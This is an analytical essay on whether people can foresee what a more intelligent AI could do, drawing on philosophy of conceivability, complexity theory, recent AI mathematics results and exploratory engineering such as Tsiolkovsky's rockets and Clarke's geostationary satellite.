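# Can less intelligent minds imagine what a much more intelligent AI could do?

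## The argument and what "imagine" can mean

Whether people can anticipate what an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves could do is an open question. It matters to anyone who forecasts AI, plans against its dangers or drafts laws for it, because they have to reason about systems whose work they could not do themselves. The usual answer is that people can foresee achievements beyond their own abilities, because imagining an achievement is easier than accomplishing it, at least until the AI gets too far ahead of them.

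The extreme case is superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's tentative 2014 definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper on whether machines could be legal persons, gives the range as "almost all meaningful fields" and describes superintelligence as still hypothetical. A usable definition is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. This sets a higher standard of human performance to exceed but requires fewer domains. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain.

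### Romero's argument

Sumit Moitra and Alberto Romero discussed the usual answer, and the obvious objection to it, in the comments of Romero's AI newsletter, *The Algorithmic Bridge*, which Moitra reads. The exchange is undated, but it most likely appeared in an open question thread that the newsletter's archive lists on 28 July 2022.

Moitra asked how anyone could start to imagine what AI will do if it becomes more intelligent than humans. Romero replied that if Moitra were a virtuoso violinist, Romero could easily understand that Moitra plays very well, despite being less intelligent "in that sense". He concluded that imagining that something is possible generally takes less intelligence than doing it. He wrote "generally" because instinctive actions take no imagination. His harder example was a theory uniting gravity with quantum mechanics, which physicists have sought for most of a century.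 He could imagine a future AI finding one, though he certainly could not find it himself. But he added that if AI's intelligence keeps rising and has no upper limit, human intelligence will at some point be too little "to even start imagining" what the AI can do.

Moitra thought this was only partly right. He said a chimpanzee might understand that a human can count more bananas than it can, but asked whether it could realise that the human brain can create something like calculus. The violin example works, he said, because people already know the instrument, and the unified theory example works because Einstein had already thought of it. Neither example covers questions that nobody knows exist. Romero replied that the second part of his answer was meant to cover those, and Moitra agreed.

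As numbered premises, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs:

1. For most achievements, imagining the achievement takes less intelligence than producing it.
2. Some achievements that a smarter AI could produce, and people could not, take no more intelligence to imagine than people have.
3. So people can imagine some of what a smarter AI could do.
4. The intelligence of AI can rise without limit, while human intelligence stays where it is.
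5. The intelligence needed to imagine achievements also rises without limit as the achievements get harder.
6. So at some level of AI intelligence there are achievements that people cannot imagine.

Lines 1 to 3 are the first part of Romero's argument, and lines 4 to 6 are the second. He states premises 1 and 4 outright, but he only illustrates premise 2 and never mentions premise 5. The argument needs both 2 and 5. Suppose *d(x)* is the intelligence it takes to do *x*, *m(x)* is the intelligence it takes to imagine *x*, and *h* is human intelligence. Premise 1 is then that *m(x)* < *d(x)*. If a feat is beyond human powers, *d(x)* is greater than *h*, but *m(x)* may be greater than *h* too, because a feat could be far too hard to do and still slightly too hard to think of. The examples therefore have to include cases where *m(x)* ≤ *h* < *d(x)*, and the unified theory is meant to be one.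 The second part has a similar gap. An AI with no upper limit can do things of any difficulty, but if *m(x)* levels off below *h* as *d(x)* rises, people can imagine all of them.

Premise 4 is stronger than it has to be. It is usually supported by the idea, also described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, that an AI at roughly human level could create a more intelligent one, which could then create one more intelligent still. But a sequence can rise at every step and still have a limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2. For the argument to work, the AI only has to pass the point beyond which humans can't imagine what it could do. If Moitra is right about the chimpanzee, a finite gap is enough, since human intelligence is finite and calculus is already beyond the chimpanzee. He offered this as an intuition, without experimental evidence.

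Romero's wording of the conclusion is also too strong. An AI past the critical point could presumably still play the violin and find the unified theory, so people could at least begin to imagine what it could do. They would miss the rest, so the claim in line 6 is only that people could not imagine some of its achievements.

The discussion so far treats intelligence as a single quantity, like height. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki that human and machine intelligence do not compare on one scale, because a system can exceed people in some respects and merely differ from them in others. If so, there may be no single point at which people stop understanding what AI does. They might lose track of its mathematics while still following its legal briefs.

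Two factual questions bear on the argument. One is whether achievements are easier to name than to produce, on which computer science has exact results. The other is whether some ideas are permanently beyond human minds, on which philosophers disagree. But first we need to consider what "imagine" can mean.

### Outcomes and methods

Romero and Moitra use "imagine" to mean several things, and the argument leads to a different result for each. It helps to separate outcomes from methods. An outcome is what an agent brings about, such as a won game or a proved theorem, and a method is the moves, plan or design it uses to do so.

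A person can name an outcome, that is, state it, whether or not it is possible. She can also judge it possible if she has good reason to think that logic and the laws of nature allow it. She may be able to devise a method for achieving it. If not, she may still recognise one, meaning that when shown a plan, she can tell before it is carried out that it would work. If she does not understand the plan at first, she may understand it once it is explained.

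Work on AI already contains versions of the last two grades. Pierucci and colleagues cite Artiles and co-workers, who define an "alien space of science" as research directions that are coherent but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Once somebody formulates such a direction, other scientists can state and evaluate it, so people may recognise an idea they failed to devise. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes Strong Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people, despite their limited memory, speed and attention, could understand the intelligent systems of the future if they had enough time, concise explanations and memory devices. The rival view is that machines will use alien concepts, which matter to what the machine computes and which humans are fundamentally unable to comprehend.

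Here is how the violin, the unified theory and a perpetual motion machine (a device that does useful work forever with no energy supply) fare on each grade.

| | Superb violin playing | A theory uniting gravity and quantum mechanics | A perpetual motion machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge it possible | Yes, people do it | Probably | No, physics forbids it |
| Devise the method | Only trained players | No accepted theory so far | There is none |
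| Recognise the method when shown | Hardly, for a non-player | Specialists, in part | There is none |
| Understand it after explanation | Largely | Specialists, probably | Only why each design fails |

Vallicella's *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology* gives the old rule that whatever is actual is possible. A man who sees that his cat has escaped into the yard knows that the cat could escape. The violin example works for outcomes for the same reason: Romero has heard virtuosos, so he does not need to imagine that virtuosity is possible. This makes the example a poor test of foresight. It is also weaker on methods than it first appears, because the listener judges a performance after hearing it. If someone had given him two sets of fingerings beforehand, he could not have said which would work. A teacher could explain the difference, but the listener would still be unable to play.

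With the unified theory, Romero is claiming both that a consistent theory of this kind exists and that some mind could find it. Physicists have decent grounds for the first claim, since nature must behave in some way where gravity and quantum effects both matter. The second is a reasonable hope. Whether someone could recognize such a theory depends on their expertise. A specialist could check whether a proposed theory is consistent and whether it reproduces the known equations in the conditions where they already hold, though only experiment could show it to be true. Romero could presumably make neither check. Moitra's remark about Einstein also applies here. Romero can name this outcome in a few words because physicists had already done the work of conceiving it, and that work may have been hard.

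The example of a perpetual motion machine shows that we can name something without knowing whether it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007, revised 2023) defines the logically possible as whatever is consistent with the laws of logic, and the physically possible as whatever is consistent with the laws of nature. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible, but it would violate the conservation of energy. The entry also mentions technological possibility, with the example that one cannot travel from Rome to New York in less than three hours. A superintelligence might make that trip possible, but it could not change the conservation of energy. If physicists have that law right, no superintelligence will build a perpetual motion machine, even though a person can imagine one doing so. She can also reject a proposed design for such a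 machine without being able to find its flaw.

### Picturing and conceiving

People often say they cannot imagine something when they mean that they cannot picture it. René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; 1996 edition) showed that failing to picture something is different from failing to understand it. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes compares a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He understands both equally well, but he can picture only the triangle's sides. Thinking of a chiliagon may bring up a blurred many-sided shape, but he notes that the same image would come to mind for a figure with ten thousand sides, so it doesn't help him tell the two apart. He can understand a pentagon without an image, or he can picture its five sides, which takes more effort.

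Understanding lets us distinguish figures that look the same in the blurred image. The angles inside a figure of *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees. Anyone who knows this formula can calculate differences that no one can see. The angles of a regular chiliagon, which has a thousand sides, add up to 179,640 degrees, or 179.64 degrees at each corner. In a regular figure with ten thousand sides, each corner is 179.964 degrees.

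An older English version of the *Meditations on First Philosophy* uses "conceive" where the Cambridge translation uses "understand", and "conceive" became the usual term. Even if nobody can picture a superintelligence at work, people may still be able to reason about it. Vivid pictures are also weak evidence of what is possible, as the debate about conceiving and possibility shows.

### From conceivable to possible

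Stephen Yablo argued in 1993 that conceiving is a guide to what is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his account, a person can conceive of a claim if she can imagine a world that she takes to make it true. She need not fill in every detail of that world. Conceiving of the claim gives her evidence that it is possible, much as seeing gives her evidence of what is in front of her, though she may be mistaken and later facts may overturn the evidence. *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes Yablo's view that philosophers have found no serious alternative basis for claims about possibility, calls this perhaps exaggerated, and lists six alternatives.

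Peter van Inwagen replied in 1998 that when people try to imagine remote possibilities, they leave out too much detail for the attempt to count. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) retells his best example. Someone imagines a scientist accepting the Nobel Prize, thanking everyone who helped him create transparent iron, and holding up what looks like a sheet of glass. The scene fits a world that contains transparent iron, but it fits equally well a world in which some scientists are staging a parody of the ceremony or have conspired to fool the public. To exclude those other worlds, the person would have to imagine the iron itself, including whatever arrangement of atoms lets the light through.

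The same point applies to Romero's future AI. He presumably pictures a machine that prints equations and physicists who are delighted with them, but the picture would be no different if the machine had made a subtle mistake.

The weakness is easy to see in mathematics. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1900 anyone could imagine a mathematician proving it, and could as easily imagine one finding a counterexample. Mathematical truths are necessary, so only one of these outcomes was ever possible, and Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that the theorem is true. Van Inwagen makes the same point about philosophers' arguments. A dualist starts from the possibility that he exists and nothing material does, while a materialist starts from the possibility that he exists and nothing immaterial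 does. The two premises are equally easy to imagine, but the philosophers use them to reach contradictory conclusions.

Another, less careful inference goes from "I see no contradiction in it" to "it is possible". Van Inwagen compares this to reading a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable, but may not mark all of them, and concluding that every unmarked island is habitable. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "negative conceivability" for cases where a person cannot rule something out. Often this is only because she does not know the relevant facts. Someone who does not know what water is made of, for example, can conceive of water without hydrogen.

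Chalmers nonetheless thinks that one kind of conceivability guarantees possibility. It requires, among other things, a verdict that no further reasoning could overturn, as reached by a thinker "free of all cognitive limitations". This standard fits the present question poorly, because the people doing the imagining are by hypothesis the limited party. Meeting it would also tell a forecaster too little, because the possibility Chalmers means includes worlds with different laws of nature, and a perpetual motion machine might work in some of them.

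Van Inwagen accepts that people know what is possible in daily life, in mathematics, and wherever they can reason from facts about how the world is put together. He doubts their judgment about possibilities far removed from these, and compares it to judging physical distance. People who judged correctly how far away a nearby object was went on to misjudge, with the same confidence, how far away the Moon and stars were. By that measure, some claims about AI are close to what people already know (a better battery, a faster proof of a known theorem) and others are very remote. His side and Yablo's still disagree about how much detail an imagined world needs before it counts as evidence.

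For present purposes, van Inwagen seems right about bare naming, but his worry matters less when knowledge constrains the imagining. Timothy Williamson, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, describes a rock that slides down a mountain into a bush. Someone who wonders where the rock would have ended up without the bush can visualise it bouncing down the slope into the lake, and may thereby come to know that it would have landed there. Her imagining can be trusted because her knowledge of rocks and slopes guides it. If she imagines a perpetual motion wheel while holding the conservation of energy fixed, the wheel slows down and stops. In such cases, most of the evidence comes from the physics.

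### Referring to what nobody can picture

A weak chess player in a difficult position can say "the best move here" and refer to a move that she cannot find. The phrase means a legal move that no other legal move improves on, and the position determines which move that is. At least one such move exists because chess is a finite game, so each legal move leads to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides then play perfectly. If several moves tie, "a best move" would be more accurate. She cannot picture the move and might dismiss it if a friend suggested it, but she knows that it is legal and at least as good as the one she is about to play.

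Ordinary words can work this way too. On Chalmers's theory of meaning, one layer of the meaning of "water" amounts to a description, roughly "the drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers", and the word refers to whatever fits it. So people could talk about H₂O for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

Pierucci and colleagues draw the corresponding distinction for language models, between designating a pattern in a model's internal activity and interpreting it. Researchers designate a pattern when they pick it out using a set of coordinates or an experimental procedure. They can then measure when it is active, alter it and record how the model's behaviour changes. To interpret the pattern, they would have to say what it represents. The paper's central claim is that no adequate human concept may exist for some patterns. Pierucci and colleagues describe whether trained models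 contain any such patterns as an empirical question.

The same paper argues more formally that designation has limits too. One can list all the finite descriptions in a language, but no such list can cover every property of an infinite set of internal states, so some properties have no description. This is correct for the idealised case, but it applies to any speaker of such a language, including a superintelligence, and not just to humans. Also, a real computer has only finitely many states. With *N* states there are 2ᴺ properties, and somebody could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it, though the list might be too long for anyone to read.

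A phrase can refer even to Moitra's unasked questions. Someone who speaks of "whatever stands to us as calculus stands to the chimpanzee" has referred to that thing, if it exists, but she has learned almost nothing about it and has not added it to a list of things to prepare for. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, a forum post, uses the name "exhaustive free association" for the habit of ruling out every candidate that comes to mind and concluding that none remain. This is usually good enough for planning a party, because the host has been to many parties, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence.

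If imagining an achievement only means naming it, premise 5 looks false. A short phrase can refer to an achievement of any difficulty, so the intelligence needed to imagine achievements levels off and never exceeds what people have. The first part of Romero's argument also holds on this reading, but it helps a forecaster very little, since people can name perpetual motion machines as easily as unified theories. The argument is worth having only if "imagine" means judging an outcome possible, recognising a method, or understanding one after explanation, and neither part is obvious in those senses.

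## Why an achievement is easier to name than to produce

The phrase "the prime factors of 8,051" names its answer before anybody knows what the answer is. If a friend suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication shows that they give 8,051, and a few small divisions confirm that both are prime. Finding the pair without help takes longer. Someone who divides 8,051 by each prime in order, starting with 2, doesn't succeed until the 23rd prime, which is 83.

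The extra work here requires patience more than intelligence, because a child who can do long division could finish the search. But someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can rewrite it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) and get the factors much sooner. The work needed to find an answer therefore depends on which methods the finder knows, and a faster method may exist even when one method requires a long search.

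Finding a number's prime factors by trying every candidate becomes impractical when the factors are large. If a number is the product of two 150-digit primes, checking those primes by school multiplication takes about 22,500 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. Finding them by trial division would mean trying more than 10¹⁴⁶ primes. Better methods exist, but with every published method for ordinary computers, the work of finding the factors grows faster than the work of checking them as the numbers get larger.

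Naming an achievement is easier than producing it because a description can pick out the achievement without giving a practical way to produce it. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives an example from mathematics. The largest known prime when he wrote was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. There are infinitely many primes, so the phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" picks out exactly one number, but writing down the phrase does not break the record. Aaronson explains that there is a known fast procedure for getting the digits of the record prime from the expression 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, but none for getting the digits of the next prime from the phrase.

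### What mathematicians have proved and what they conjecture

Complexity theory, the subject of Aaronson's essay, studies how the number of steps a computer needs grows with the length of the problem. A method counts as fast if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a fast method can check. For example, if the problem is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the number 83 is evidence that the answer is yes.

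Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer without being given evidence. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP problem, which was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) covered talk of unpublished breakthroughs the same day, but nobody has produced a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems finding an answer takes far more work than checking one. Even if this were proved, factoring might still turn out to be easy, because the proof would show only that some NP problem has no method that is fast on every case.

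Two results that AI companies announced in the autumn of 2026 suggest opposite things about the width of the gap. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula of a standard form can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Checking one choice of settings is fast. The hypothesis holds that finding a choice that works takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than that, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that it is still not fast enough to put 3-SAT in P. If the result holds, the gap between checking and finding is narrower than most people assumed, but it remains.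 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. All three have warned against treating their involvement as certification.

On 23 November both companies published proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table of 13 rows, NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes, each expands to more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have shortcuts for the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. If he was right, anyone can define the permanent in a line, but no efficient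 sequence of additions and multiplications can compute it. Three independently written checking programs have accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though there is no public record of a full review by human experts. The result does not imply that P and NP differ, but Aaronson said that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

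The gap between naming and producing does not depend on any of these conjectures. Take a consistent formal system *S* that covers ordinary arithmetic, and use the method Kurt Gödel devised in 1931 to write a sentence about itself: "This sentence has no proof in *S* shorter than 10²⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, one could verify the proof within *S* and so refute the sentence. But a consistent system cannot both prove and refute the same sentence. The sentence is therefore true, and any proof of it in *S* must have at least 10²⁰ symbols. Such a proof exists, because in principle one can check in *S* that no shorter string of symbols proves the sentence. Eight billion people, each writing one symbol a second for eighty years, could write about 2 × 10¹⁹ symbols, which is at most about a fifth of the proof.

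So premise 2 of Romero's argument is true if "imagine" means "name", because people can state some achievements in a line that they could never produce by hand. The example is artificial, because nobody wants that proof and the short argument outside *S* already shows that the sentence is true. Problems mathematicians care about are a better test.

### Open problems as a test

A mathematician who states an open problem is asking for a proof or disproof that she cannot produce. AI systems have now attempted many of these problems. Mathematics also has an unusually reliable way to check proofs. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it.

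Reports of AI success are not always reliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was retracted because GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao has also noted that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.

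*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released on 1 September 2026 to try to deal with both difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site that were open in August, looking for ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. It works without internet access or human help, but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

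A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts outside the benchmark's rules, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000, Astra resolved three more, while 172 attempts at 56 of the others all failed. These scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money putting it into Lean. A proof is easy to check only after somebody has formalised it, which can take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

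The oldest of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of *n* different whole numbers in which no two groups of numbers have the same sum. The powers of two always work, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, but the largest number can sometimes be smaller, as in 3, 5, 6, 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. In another of the five, Erdős and two colleagues asked for a kind of infinite graph that they suspected existed, and Astra proved that it does not. In both cases, the people who posed the problem stated it exactly but expected the wrong answer.

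By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, although the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked it to.

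Independent checking of the manuscripts is far from complete. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, which anyone can rerun, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to have serious errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

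Experts have gone furthest in checking a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI claims in its manuscripts that none has a real part above 7/8 or, in a weaker version, above 11/12. Human experts have worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques the proof uses, believed in late October that the weaker version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026).

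A stronger result soon followed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and released 17 million lines of Lean. A day later independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If all the zeros have real part 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8, so the claim in OpenAI's manuscripts is true even if their arguments have gaps. Riemann could state his hypothesis in a sentence, but finding a proof took 167 years, while checking the Lean version took about a day.

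People can check a proof without fully understanding it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge published no version for human readers because Claude's attempts at one came to more than 250,000 pages. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code for another proof matched the problem, which satisfied them that an OpenAI model had proved Yang–Mills theory mathematically sound. Physicists use the equations of this theory for three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the five as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

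Their method depends on somebody having stated the problem correctly. A proof-checking program confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, which may not be the statement people have in mind. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, came as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen still thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Stating a problem in a form that a machine can check takes skill, even though putting it into words is easy.

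Premise 2 requires people to name things that they could not have done themselves, and most of these results do not show that. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, which other mathematicians are still checking. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit. The record does support the claims that people regularly name achievements well before anyone can produce them, and that an AI can then produce some of these first.

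### Achievements that nobody named first

Romero allowed for exceptions when he wrote that imagining "generally" takes less intelligence than doing. Natural selection produced the eye without anyone describing it first. A toddler walks without knowing how balance works. In 1928 Alexander Fleming found that a mould had killed bacteria in one of his dishes, though he had not set out to make an antibiotic. Producing these things took little or no intelligence, and describing them in advance would have taken a great deal, so premise 1 fails for them. An AI that searches by trial and error could also find something that neither it nor anyone else had thought of.

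In other cases, such as Moitra's example of calculus, the achievement is finding the question or the concept. The derivative of a function *f* at *x* is the number that (*f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*)) / *h* approaches as *h* shrinks to zero. Someone who can describe the derivative this precisely already has the concept, so imagining it is almost the same as producing it. But people could name some of what calculus does long before they had it. Archimedes worked out the area of a segment of a parabola in the third century BC, and any of his readers could have asked for the areas under other curves without having any idea of the general method for finding them.

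Mathematicians spend much of their effort on this kind of work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". (A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one.) AI may already be doing some of this work. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, not anyone at OpenAI, came up with certain questions in the October release, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Root.cz also says that several of the November results come from a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is now creating general tools as well as solving single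 problems. It is too early to know how much of that framework is new.

People can also name some outcomes that they have no known quick way to check. A delivery driver can confirm that a route through forty towns is under 1,000 miles by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that it is the shortest. The best move in chess is even harder to check, because showing that a move wins requires an answer to every reply the opponent could make, then to every reply after that. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, on boards of any size and without the rule that ends long games in a draw, no fast method can decide who wins from every position. The theorem does not strictly apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board, but a weak player similarly has no practical way to confirm that a suggested move is the best one.

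It is harder to check whether a plan is good for people than whether a chess move is good. The rules of chess at least define winning, but people disagree about what is good for them, and a plan's effects may take decades to appear. Nobody can write the goal in Lean and run a checker on the result. The first part of Romero's argument is therefore stronger for mathematics than for the plans and policies where people most want to foresee what an AI could do.

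### Some achievements and all achievements

Line 3 of the argument concludes that people can imagine some of what a smarter AI could do. The open problems support this well for outcomes. It does not follow that people can imagine everything a smarter AI could do, though that mistake is easy to make.

Listing more examples of superhuman achievements does not show how much of what an AI could do is imaginable to people. Anyone who offers an example has imagined it, at least well enough to name it, so the list would contain only imaginable achievements whether they made up nearly all of what an AI could do or a tiny part of it.

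A computer can print every possible statement in a formal language such as Lean, in order, so in principle people could name any achievement that can be stated in it. In practice, they could read very few of the statements. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a person who read one a second for eighty years would get through about 2.5 billion. She could read any one of them, but she will never see most of them, and she has no way to tell which ones would matter to her. Bloom's 68 conjectures are all questions that someone had already thought worth asking. Solving every one would show that a model can do a great deal of what people have imagined, but it would not show how much else the model could do.

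## What known physics says about technology nobody can yet build

Known physics allows a spacecraft to travel at half the speed of light, but not at twice the speed of light. As with the perpetual motion machine, a person needs facts about the world, not just a description, to tell which is possible.

Physics can set both a lower and an upper bound on what a more capable designer could do. If known science shows that a design would work, a more capable designer could at least copy it. Even a superintelligence couldn't do what a law of nature forbids.

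### Designing ahead of the tools

Exploratory engineering is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's name for designing things that nobody yet has the tools to make. As quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he likens it to the first phase of ordinary engineering, when engineers sketch a concept and calculate whether it would work. Exploratory engineers stop there because they want to learn what future tools could produce.

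Drexler gives the example of rockets. In the early 20th century, nobody had the metalworking techniques or expertise to build a large aerospace vehicle. But the physics of rockets was well understood, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure fairly accurately. People who studied the subject were confident that multistage rockets burning chemical fuel could reach orbit.

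In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated what a rocket would need to reach orbit, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts. He concluded that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not. A rocket that starts with mass *m*₀ and has mass *m*₁ left after burning its fuel gains a speed of *v* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 10 km per second, including an allowance for air resistance and steering. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves the engine at about 4.4 km per second, so the rocket must start about ten times as heavy as it ends up. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at about 1 km per second, it would have to start about 22,000 times as heavy as it ends up.

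Drexler says that the method explores the "timeless implications of known physical law" and not the "time-bound consequences of human actions" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*). It therefore doesn't address when anyone will build a technology, who will pay for it or whether anyone will want it. It also excludes any design that depends on undiscovered science or is too complicated to analyse.

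Because of these omissions, the result is only a lower bound. If one design reaches some level of performance, the best design that physics allows must reach at least that level. A cleverer engineer may find a better design, or use an effect nobody has discovered yet, but the first design would still work. Unlike forecasters, exploratory engineers can choose a design because it is easy to analyse, and make each part stronger than the calculation requires in case the calculation is slightly off. Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book on machines that build with atomic precision, has an appendix on the method, including a section on "Confidence despite reduced detail".

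### Clarke's satellite

Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal in Wireless World for relaying radio and television from space shows how much a person can establish from known physics. A television station of the time served an area about a hundred miles across, and no chain of relay towers could cross an ocean. Clarke proposed putting a station above the equator in an orbit that takes exactly one day, so that it would turn with the Earth and stay fixed in the sky.

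The size of this orbit follows from Newton's laws. At a distance *r* from the Earth's centre, gravity produces an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Earth's mass. A body that completes a circle of radius *r* in time *T* needs an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting the two equal gives

*r*³ = *GMT*² / 4π².

For the Earth, *GM* is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s². *T* should be 86,164 seconds, the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars. The Earth needs about four more minutes to bring the Sun back to the same place in the sky, which makes the day 24 hours. The formula then gives *r*³ = 7.496 × 10²² m³, so *r* is about 42,164 km, or 35,786 km above the equator. Clarke rounded *r* to 42,000 km.

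He also worked out how much power the station would need. A simple aerial radiating *P* watts produces a field of 6.85√*P*/*d* volts per metre at a distance of *d* metres. The American standard for FM radio was 50 millionths of a volt per metre, and producing that field at 42,000 km takes 94 kilowatts. Aiming the signal at the Earth reduces this about eightyfold, to 1.2 kilowatts. London's television service was using about 3 kilowatts to reach less than fifty miles.

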